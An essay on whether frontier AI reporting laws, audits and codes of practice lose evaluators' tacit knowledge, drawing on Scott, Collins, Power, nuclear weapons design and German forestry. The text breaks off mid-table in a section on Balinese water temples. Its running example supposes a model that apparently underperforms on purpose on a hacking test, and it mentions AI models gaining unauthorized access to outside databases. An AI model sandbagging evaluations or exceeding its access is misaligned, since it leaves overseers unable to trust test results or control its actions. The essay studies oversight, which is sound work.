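# Do AI Oversight Rules Discard the Tacit Knowledge That Safety Depends On?

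## Legibility, tacit knowledge and the question between them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities. Laws, audits and the companies' own policies require them to document, in a form outsiders can read, what they tested, how the model scored and what score would have been too high. Critics of similar requirements in other fields have complained for decades that such paperwork fails to capture practitioners' unwritten skill and sometimes displaces it. It is unclear whether the complaint holds for AI.

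Suppose a model scores 12 percent on a test of breaking into computer networks, well under the company's limit of 50. A researcher who has run such tests for three years reads the model's attempts and does not believe the score. The model gave up on several tasks after one failed command, which earlier versions never did. A few of its mistakes also seem odd to her for a model that writes code this well, though she could not say exactly what a normal mistake would look like. The reporting form has fields only for the test, the score, the limit and the date. She fills it in correctly, and the regulator sees the score but not her reasons for doubting it.

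Her suspicion may be only a mood, in which case leaving it out of the record lost nothing of value, but if it is right, the model is more dangerous than the record indicates.

### Legibility and metis

The political scientist James C. Scott supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He observed that early modern governments knew very little about their subjects, often not even who they were or what land they held. To fix this, officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers. Scott called their goal legibility, and something is legible when it is arranged or described so that a distant authority can read, compare and act on it.

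Scott's example of the beehive shows that making something legible can mean rearranging it, not just describing it. Taking honey from an old straw hive often destroyed the colony. The modern hive has removable frames, with gaps of exactly the width that bees leave open, so the keeper can lift out a frame, inspect it and take some honey while the colony survives. In this case, the redesign that made the hive legible also benefited the bees.

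Descriptions can also turn into rearrangements. Scott compares official records to abridged maps, which show only the slice of reality that interests the official. Once a state puts its power behind such a map, people start remaking the territory to match. A register that officials drew up to tax landowners ends up creating the system of ownership it lists, because its categories have the force of law. (His best-known case is the German forests that officials simplified first on paper and then on the ground.)

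These maps tend to leave out the practical, local knowledge that people gain by experience, which Scott calls by the Greek word metis. When a large ship nears a major port, the captain typically hands control to a local pilot. The captain knows navigation, which works on any ocean, but the pilot knows this harbor's tides, sandbars and unmarked reefs, and the way the wind comes off a particular headland. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another port, yet captains, harbormasters and marine insurers all agree that the pilot's judgment should prevail in this one. Factories and offices run on similar knowledge, which is why production nearly stops during a work-to-rule strike, when workers follow every regulation to the letter.

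The simplifications Scott criticizes also made public health measures and relief for the poor possible, and he does not conclude that states should leave everything illegible. The great disasters in his book also required an ideology of total planning, an authoritarian state to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. A reporting duty for AI companies does not obviously involve any of these, so we cannot simply use his worst cases to predict its effects.

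### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Metis overlaps with tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. But some metis consists of rules of thumb that practitioners can readily state, such as taking maple syrup off the heat when small bubbles mass on the surface, though this rule helps most for someone who has let a batch boil over before.

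The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. Polanyi's explanation was that people can describe what they are attending to, but are unsure, or wholly ignorant, about the many details they rely on to do so. If they focus on one of those details, it loses the meaning it had. The researcher reading the model's attempts is attending to whether the model was really trying, and she relies on hundreds of details of wording and timing that she has never listed.

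"Cannot tell" covers several situations, though. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguished them by what prevents people from writing the knowledge down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, either because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert doesn't realize that the other person lacks it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins recalls his first published paper, from 1974, on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. They had to spend time with people who had already built one, and much of what they learned turned out to be relational. A report can record this sort of knowledge, a bit at a time, if somebody thinks to ask for it.

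Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people can in principle spell this out too. But reading a description of balance does not keep a beginner upright, so a report might include the finding without passing on the skill.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals acquire it by taking part in that community's life. The rules of a language are the standard example. Collins also uses the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Collins foresees no way to write out this kind of knowledge. A report can include a verdict such as "this was not a serious attempt at the task", but only readers from the same community will know what it means, and others have to take it on trust.

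All three usually occur together, and Collins points out that they feel the same to the person who has them. "I can't explain it" is therefore weak evidence that nobody could. Scott retells a story from medical training about a doctor around 1900 who was extraordinarily good at spotting early syphilis but didn't know how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks before the three of them realized that he was picking up a slight tremor of the eyes. Doctors then began to use the tremor widely as a symptom. Scott has the story secondhand, but this plainly can happen. In the AI example, the researcher could have written down immediately that the model quit early, but the form had no field for it. Her sense that the mistakes were odd might take weeks of similar observation to put into words, or might never be put into words.

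### Four ways to discard it

The claim that a requirement "discards" tacit knowledge can mean at least four things, which call for different evidence.

| Mechanism | What happens | Test to put to a case |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The record leaves the knowledge out, though people still have it and use it | Do practitioners still act on things that the record does not contain? |
| Diversion | Time and attention move from the work to its documentation | Did people do less of the work itself because of the paperwork? |
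| Gaming | People reshape their practice to satisfy the measure instead of the purpose behind it | Did the measure improve while the thing it stood for did not? |
| Atrophy | A skill disappears because nobody uses, rewards or teaches it any longer | If the requirement ended tomorrow, could people still do what they did before it? |

Every record omits something, and omission by itself need not make anything less safe. A harbor log contains almost nothing of what the pilot knows, but ships still dock because the pilot is on the bridge. Omission becomes dangerous when the person making the decision has only the record. A sparse form does little harm if the researcher can hold up a release by talking to a manager, but it could lead a board or regulator that sees nothing else to approve a dangerous model. Judging whether an omission matters therefore requires knowing who makes the decision and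 what else they have heard.

Diversion always takes effort away from other work, but it may be worthwhile, since an engineer who has to write out her reasoning sometimes finds a mistake in it. Gaming happens when decisions depend on a simplified measure. If a release depends on a score, people have a reason to work on the score itself. Atrophy is slower, and omission can contribute to it, because an organization that trains newcomers from its documents passes on only what the documents contain. Some lost skills are not worth mourning. Scott quotes older Indonesian seamen who remark that "with charts and compasses, anyone can steer," and he is glad that washboards are gone.

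### The bomb designers

Atrophy is hard to document, since a vanished skill leaves few traces. The best-known study of how it might happen in engineering concerns nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb by letting the practical skill die out. They make the argument in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work they published in 1995. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, which is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and hand over impersonally. An audit file consists entirely of such knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi claim that a complete file of explicit knowledge would not be enough to build a weapon.

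Part of their evidence is testimony, reported at length in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, from designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. The designers used computer models of up to a million lines of code, but they did not think the models could replace judgment. They considered a prediction of explosive yield pretty good if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it. By one account, the programs explained at most 95 percent of the physics and sometimes only half. The rest depended on a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One designer had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic." A newcomer needed about five years of working alongside senior people to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers.

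The factories also relied on judgment. When workers found a nick or scratch on a component, they sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests per weapon system per month. The paperwork existed to get each question to someone with the skill to answer it.

Attempts to copy a technology test the role of tacit knowledge more rigorously than testimony does. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full backing to copy it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their chief designer later recalled that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several British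 scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Missing know-how does not explain the whole delay, since the Soviets also had to build a plutonium industry in a country the war had wrecked. The first tests of the later nuclear states also all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie concedes that this counts against a strong version of the thesis. On a careful reading, documents saved the copiers much less work than one would expect, though they did build working bombs.

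Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* gives some support to the prediction that the skill could vanish. Ten years after the United States set out to maintain its warheads without test explosions, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration said that the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding would fit in one bus. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how new experimental facilities and supercomputers helped the laboratories recruit and train another generation. It also reports that laboratory managers still say the reliability of the stockpile rests on expert judgment. So one skill declined while a related one grew. The end of testing caused this, not a reporting rule. The narrower lesson for oversight is that good records will not preserve a skill after people stop using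 it.

### What auditors look at

A complete file can contain little information about the work. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and doubted that audits could deliver the assurance people expected from them. An auditor can rarely watch the work, so she examines the organization's internal control system, meaning the procedures, sign-offs and records through which it monitors itself. Organizations respond by presenting their performance in a form that can be audited, and the auditor may end up verifying the paperwork instead of the work. Power adds that audits bring their own values into an organization, often with unintended effects.

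In the AI example, an auditor could confirm that the researcher ran the test, that a manager signed the form and that the company filed both on time. None of these facts would help the auditor judge whether the model gave up too early.

Power's sweeping thesis treats medical, financial and quality audits as instances of one idea, which makes it hard to say what would count against it. Critics asked by what mechanism the effects persist, and Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, points to the model in Power (2021), *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, as an answer. The model begins with the audit trail. People who must leave a traceable account of what they did become disposed to produce more such accounts, and the practice sustains and extends itself. But Power (2021) also says that auditing does not inherently subvert an organization's values and may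 enhance them. That is much milder than the 1999 book's reputation suggests, and it leaves the matter to be settled case by case.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

The researcher may not have the knowledge that the discussion so far has assumed she has. Her feeling about the odd mistakes could come from one memorable failure two years ago, or from a dislike of the team that built the model. Scott, who is very sympathetic to practical knowledge, admits that people who have a method that works but don't know why it works are more likely to draw false inferences from what they see.

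Experts also have interests that can bias their claims about tacit knowledge, and outsiders cannot tell whether a skill that nobody can write down exists. MacKenzie's chapter recommends taking the bomb designers' testimony "with a pinch of salt," because some of it was part of a fight against a ban on nuclear testing, and because an elite whose occupation is under threat has a strong reason to call its skill irreplaceable. Scott notes that guilds have often treated their knowledge as a monopoly.

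Illegibility can hide worse things than bluffing. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong answered Scott with a case from the sixth-century Roman empire. The emperor Justinian could not see into the countryside, where the hired men of a landlord called Flavius Apion beat tenants who displeased him. DeLong doubts that the tenants felt freed by the emperor's ignorance. Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so he ran the office that might have looked into the beatings.

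An outsider who cannot follow an expert's reasons can still check the expert's results, given enough of them, which partly solves the problem. In Scott's own example, laboratory tests confirmed the syphilis doctor's diagnoses long before anyone knew about the tremor. Someone could check the researcher's doubt in the same way, by rerunning the test, pushing the model harder and seeing whether the score jumps. A judgment that a model will not cause a catastrophe is much harder to check, because catastrophes are supposed to be rare and a long record without one would look the same whether the judge was skilled or lucky.

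In the reverse case, the model scores 60, over the limit, and the same researcher says that the test is misleading in ways she cannot fully explain and that the model is safe to release. Her employer would lose a lot of money from a delay. An outsider who wanted her unwritten judgment to count in the first case has no obvious reason to ignore it in the second, except that a false reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would delay the release by some weeks.

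## What frontier AI laws and audits require companies to show

Frontier AI laws mostly require companies to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Three American states and the European Union have adopted such texts, and none of the four lists tests that a model must pass.

### Four texts and their dates

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving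 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, borrows California's definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights that the act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules.

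Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states now use the same core template. Illinois added a yearly audit requirement.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, according to the Georgetown research center CSET. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties on August 2, 2026, or a year later for models released before August 2025.

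These texts impose three kinds of duties. A company may have to disclose its own safety framework and what it did under that framework, meet a requirement that is the same for everyone, or undergo an outside examination.

| Text | In force in December 2026? | Disclosing one's own framework | Fixed requirements | Examination by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Framework on ten topics; report with each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; whistleblower protection | None, though companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
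| New York, RAISE Act | No, from January 1, 2027 | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | Incident reports within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule; statement of ownership and contacts | None |
| Illinois | No; ownership statement from January 1, 2027, framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection | Annual independent audit |
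| EU Code, safety chapter | Yes, for companies that signed | Framework and a report on each model, both to the EU's AI Office | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; measurable risk tiers; samples of test output | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions |

Of the three state laws, only California's binds developers in December 2026, and it does not require them to admit an examiner. The Illinois act sets no separate start date for its model reports, which are supposed to summarize assessments made under a framework that is not required until 2028.

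### Who writes the list

SB 53's ten framework topics include how a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages risks from its internal use of them. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The California Legislature set no threshold itself, so a company could satisfy this part of the law by picking a lenient threshold and describing it accurately.

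The fixed requirements are mostly deadlines and specific details. With each new model, the company must publish the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A standard form can record these details without losing anyone's skill. California's incident form is more worrying. It has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. An emergency office may well want a short notice quickly, but the company has no duty to add to its report later, though it may amend it. Under the EU Code, a company must follow a short first report with a longer one, provide updates at least every four weeks and submit a final analysis of causes within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

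The Code also sets more detailed requirements for the testing itself. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including, for the main risks, at least one tier above any the model has reached. They must include open-ended testing, which looks for behavior that nobody thought to write a test for. They must also leave a safety margin in case of weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the model to show its full ability. But the European Commission still leaves the choice of methods open. The recurring standards are "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art," and a recital encourages other methods if a company can show that they work at least as well.

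The states chose the topics that companies must address, and the companies write the content. This is closer to regulating a company's management system than to telling its engineers what to do, so the charge that governments have imposed checklists on AI safety does not fit the current law very well.

But a company can write a checklist for itself, and these laws give it some reason to. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. Companies are penalized for breaking their commitments, not for making weak ones. A cautious company lawyer would rather promise "we will run this test before release" than "we will satisfy ourselves that the model was really trying," because only the first is easy to prove afterward. If the lawyer prevails, the framework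 will list the steps that produce records, and the researcher will read the model's attempts only if she has time.

This prediction rests on an incentive that may be weak. A million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Damage to the company's reputation could matter more, since it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Failing to disclose such a change is therefore also a violation.

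The laws could also become more like checklists without anyone amending them. The legislatures of California and New York both declared that reporting should be mandatory, standardized and objective, but the laws they passed standardize fairly little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make.

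### One score, from statute to reader

Suppose the hypothetical researcher whose model scored 12 percent on a hacking test, against a limit of 50, works for a California company. Her case shows where judgment enters this system and where it is lost.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, so some of the reasoning behind the choice of that test and that limit may be written down. The company probably chose 50 over 30 based on a few experts' sense of what a model at each level could do to a real network, and its description doesn't have to include that judgment.

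The tester then runs the test, which takes more judgment than any other step. SB 53 doesn't specify how hard she must push the model, how many attempts she must read, or what she must do when a result looks wrong.

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. If the company does this in a meeting and she attends, she can tell the others that the model quit after one failed command. Her doubt can affect the decision if her managers take it seriously, but the law doesn't require anyone to invite her.

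The tester's doubt is most likely to disappear when the company writes its public report. The report must contain "summaries" of the assessments and their results, and "The model scored 12 percent, below our threshold of 50" is a fair summary of the result. The company may also redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. However, SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could break the law by publishing the score as proof of safety when its own tester disbelieved it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover a manager who thought the tester was being fussy.

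Finally, the company posts the report on its website, where a journalist, a competitor or a graduate student could read it. Each would see the same figures, 12 and 50. The statute requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not frameworks or model reports.

The researcher can raise her concern outside the form. Assessing these risks is her job, which makes her a "covered employee" under SB 53. She can use an anonymous channel inside the company if she believes in good faith that her information points to a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The company must send her monthly updates and share such disclosures with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, which could be too late if the release is next week. She can also go to the state's attorney general if she has reasonable cause for the same belief. Early quitting on a hacking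 test might meet that standard, but a feeling that the mistakes look odd almost certainly would not. Using the channel also means accusing her employer, which many people would hesitate to do over a test they might have misread.

The EU Code would require the company to tell the AI Office more about the same score, including how it elicited the model's abilities and how large a safety margin it applied. The company would also have to give the office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any particular attempts that materially inform understanding of a risk. The office may ask for many more samples. The company may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

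Suppose the model gave up early in a fifth of its attempts. Five random samples would then have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one such attempt (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The official reading it would still have to recognize that something was wrong, which the researcher did because she knew that earlier versions never gave up like that. An official who has read hundreds of these attempts might notice, but one who has not will see a model that failed a hard task, which was already clear from the score. Samples let a skilled reader apply that skill in a way that a summary cannot, but the Code cannot guarantee that such a reader works at the AI Office.

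### The push for audits in 2026

One way to provide the missing reader is to bring in outside assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) makes the usual case that they have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring other kinds of expertise. The case has become more urgent now that AI models have, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note, exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

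Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Other states are still developing the profession of AI auditing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 survey by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two new California measures. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

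A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI endorsed parts of it in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the Illinois act as a move from documentation to independent verification. Under the act, an auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, which requires the company to follow its own framework. She must also write a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over them. Michael Power complained that auditors end up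 examining the system of controls instead of the work, and the Illinois legislature has made examining that system part of the auditor's job.

In the earlier example of the score of 12, the auditor finds that the company complied, because it named a test in its framework, ran it, compared the result with the limit and reviewed it before release. If the framework had also promised vigorous elicitation, she could ask what the testers did and might learn about the early quitting. The scope of her audit therefore depends partly on how much the company chose to promise, so a company that promises more faces a harder audit.

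The act requires the auditing firm to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people who know frontier model safety. The firm must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but the company may make auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Some evaluators already work inside AI companies under much broader terms. The act's access clause covers only materials, and the act includes no explicit right to interview staff, so an auditor could finish the job without speaking to the researcher.

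### Levels of assurance

The fullest proposal for a deeper kind of audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026, before the Illinois act. It describes how outsiders might check both the safety claims and the actual practices of AI companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, led the work. Many of the contributors belong to organizations that assess AI models, so they have a professional stake in the idea, but they are also the people most likely to know what an assessor needs to see.

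They warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws conclusions about the whole from a simplified part, such as one component examined in isolation. This closely resembles Scott's worry about officials and their abridged maps. To avoid these errors, they recommend that auditors examine the entire organization, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

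Audits differ in depth, so the paper grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

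At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and can see risks across the whole company. AAL-2 is a proposed near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3 the auditor relies on even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything that matters. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, and the paper treats both as research goals.

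The Illinois act does not specify an audit level. An auditor could satisfy it by reading documents carefully or by spending weeks questioning the people who ran the tests, and would certify the same thing either way.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise." They propose to standardize the process but let auditors choose their own methods. Every audit would have an agreed scope and a report with the same structure, covering the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Auditors could change the scope in response to what they found, and would set their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They could also interview staff, so in the example they could ask the researcher whether she believed the score. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, because a change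 to a model can make an accurate audit misleading within days.

The paper also recommends, in tension with this, that audit procedures be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. An automated check costs little to repeat on every new version of a model, and other people can inspect it. An auditor's suspicion that a model was not trying has neither advantage. When money is short, interviews are likely to be cut before automated checks. Brundage and colleagues do reserve periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, so they have seen the problem, but it would take a firm client or regulator to keep paying for those assessments.

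### The case for standard forms

People who favor standard reports and audits have good reasons to think that more freedom for the auditor is not always better.

One reason to require a common format is to make companies' reports comparable. The California Legislature notes in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. If one company reports 12 percent on its own hacking test and a rival reports 40 percent on a different one, a regulator cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries partly so that others can verify claims about models. A common format makes it obvious when a company has left out a test, though it won't fix a bad one.

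Enforcement is another reason to make legal duties specific. An attorney general who sues has to show a court what the company failed to do, and a missed 72-hour deadline is much easier to prove than poor judgment in reading a model's attempts. Hochul made a similar complaint about the first New York text. Vague duties are also unfair to companies, which cannot know in advance whether they have complied.

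The third reason is that the company selects and pays its auditor, even in Illinois, where the General Assembly barred auditors with a financial interest in the company and payments that depend on the result. If two honest auditors rely on their own judgment and one tends to be more easily satisfied, companies will learn to hire that one. The more an audit depends on judgment that the auditor cannot explain, the harder it is for anyone to notice that she is lenient. To prevent companies from favoring lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, along with accreditation, disclosure of financial ties and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

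The Transparency Coalition supports its case for AI auditors with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company guilty of a huge fraud. The coalition argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which should keep the others honest. But Andersen approved Enron's books even though it worked in a mature profession with detailed standards and had a reputation to lose.

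The standards also have to be based on evaluations that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If a regulator required every company to use the same flawed hacking test, their scores would be comparable but could all be wrong in the same direction. Companies would also have reason to prepare their models for that particular test.

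The case for fixed rules is strong when they cover how a company hires and pays its auditor, what she may see, whom she may question and when she must report. It is much weaker when they cover how she decides whether a model performed as well as it could. She may still want a rule there, because if she misses something, she can defend herself more easily if she followed a standard method than if she relied on her own judgment. California's working groups under SB 813 will have to decide how much of that method to write down.

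## Forests and farms: what happened when states simplified them

The best-known evidence against simplifying other people's work for the benefit of distant officials comes from forestry and farming. Scott opens his book with German forests, and Bali's rice terraces are a similar, better-documented case. A third case, from the hills of northern England, is closer to AI oversight because the officials were trying to protect the public.

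### The standard tree

In the eighteenth century, German rulers valued their forests mainly for the income from the timber they could cut each year. Scott reduces their interest to that single number and says he exaggerates only slightly. To keep the income steady, foresters divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree took to grow, and cut one plot a year. This worked badly because the maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly distributed, so equal plots did not bring in equal income.

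Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to measure how much wood a forest held. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with the nail for its size. Beckmann then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they started with. If the plot was typical, he could estimate the timber in the whole forest and what it would sell for.

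Mathematicians used the formula for the volume of a cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, contained at each size. They checked their results against real trees and compiled tables by size and age for normal growing conditions. With these tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate a forest's stock, growth and future yield.

Until then, the foresters had only described the forest. Their tables left out the undergrowth, the animals and the peasants who grazed livestock and gathered food and medicine there, but all of these were still in the forest. The harm began when foresters made the forest match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and dead wood, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Inexperienced crews could now do most of the work by following a few written rules. They favored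 the Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast. Foresters had first planted it to restore overcut mixed woods, but the first crop made so much money that few of them wanted the mixed woods back.

That first crop could take eighty years to mature. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the time from planting to harvest. Peasants could no longer get much of what they had taken from the old forest, though many kept grazing livestock and poaching because the area was too large to police.

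The damage began with the second crop and, according to a forestry account that Scott quotes, took about a century to show clearly. Over two or three generations, stands of pure spruce dropped by one or two site classes, the grades that foresters use for timber, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. Scott's explanation is that the first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up over centuries, and foresters had removed the dead wood and litter that would have renewed it. Insects that specialize in spruce also had an unbroken supply of food, and storms could flatten a whole stand of identical trees. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had cleared away by putting up nesting boxes for birds and raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended.

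### How far the yield figures go

Historians disagree about why foresters began simplifying the forests. Scott writes that officials had noticed a growing shortage of wood. But *Wood shortage in the 18th century* (Schenk, 2006) describes how the historian Joachim Radkau read such complaints as a tool that feudal authorities used to restrict and discipline their subjects. Forest historians replied that the shortages were real and had begun before governments managed the forests. *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany* (Kuester, 2013) says that general or regional shortages are quite possible and that the debate has gone on since the 1980s. If the shortage was real, the spruce plantations solved a problem that customary use of the forest had failed to solve, but if it was mostly an excuse, the peasants gave up a great deal for the state's income.

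The decline in later crops is also less certain than Scott suggests. Evans, a forester who reviewed the evidence on successive tree crops, discusses 1923 reports that significant areas of second- and third-crop spruce in Saxony were growing poorly. But apart from damage from pollution and disease, he found few examples anywhere of demonstrable and widespread decline. A review for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, concludes that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany, and adds that European forests were generally growing faster than fifty years before. The loss of 20 to 30 percent may therefore be more typical of the worst sites than of German spruce as a whole.

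Faster growth does not rule out exhausted soil, because a warming climate could in principle hide it. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) found that spruce and beech trees on the region's oldest experimental plots were growing 32 to 77 percent faster than in 1960, and that the volume of wood in a stand was growing 10 to 30 percent faster. They attribute this mainly to warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons. They also infer that the resources available to the trees have not changed, which counts against steady exhaustion on those plots.

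The forestry information site Waldwissen warns that trees now reach a given size 20 to 30 years earlier, which makes yield tables and other age-based rules obsolete. The tables depended on "normal" conditions that have since changed, so a forester who thins a stand on the conventional schedule may leave too few trees.

Scott's claim that single-species forests are fragile has held up better than his claim about yields. *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* reports that growth remains above historic levels, but that severe droughts increasingly interrupt it. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stock fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and attributes the decline to climate change. The stock of pine, the other main plantation tree, grew over the same decade, so planting a single species cannot fully explain the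 decline in spruce.

It is unclear what knowledge the foresters discarded. The peasants knew many uses for the old forest, and the state ignored those uses. But nobody in 1800 understood how fungi, insects and roots kept the soil fertile, and Scott says scientists still don't entirely understand it. A forester who respected local custom might have planted the same spruce. The forests are good evidence that people will reshape something to suit how it is measured, and that the results can look excellent for eighty years, but they are weaker evidence that the state discarded a skill somebody had.

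### The water temples of Bali

In Bali the knowledge did exist, though perhaps no single person had all of it. The island's climate allows rice to grow all year, so farmers who share a river need to agree on when to plant. They traditionally set a shared calendar through ceremonies at a network of water temples. According to the magazine Rethink, which draws on the work of the anthropologist Stephen Lansing, this calendar keeps the lake that supplies the fields from ever running dry and lets farmers control pests by flooding their paddies after the harvest.

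For rice farmers, controlling pests can conflict with sharing water. When neighbors harvest and leave their fields fallow at the same time, pests have nothing to eat for miles around and die off. But neighbors who plant together also need water at the same time, and there may not be enough. If they stagger their planting, they need less water at any one time, but the pests can move from a harvested field to one where the rice is still growing.

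The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2006), announcing a talk by Lansing, describes one of his models as a cooperation game whose payoffs include ecological feedback. In a simple version, two farmers share a stream, and each harvests 100 sacks of rice if nothing goes wrong. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses *w* sacks to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each loses *p* sacks to pests.

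| | Upstream farmer's harvest | Downstream farmer's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Same planting date | 100 | 100 − *w* |
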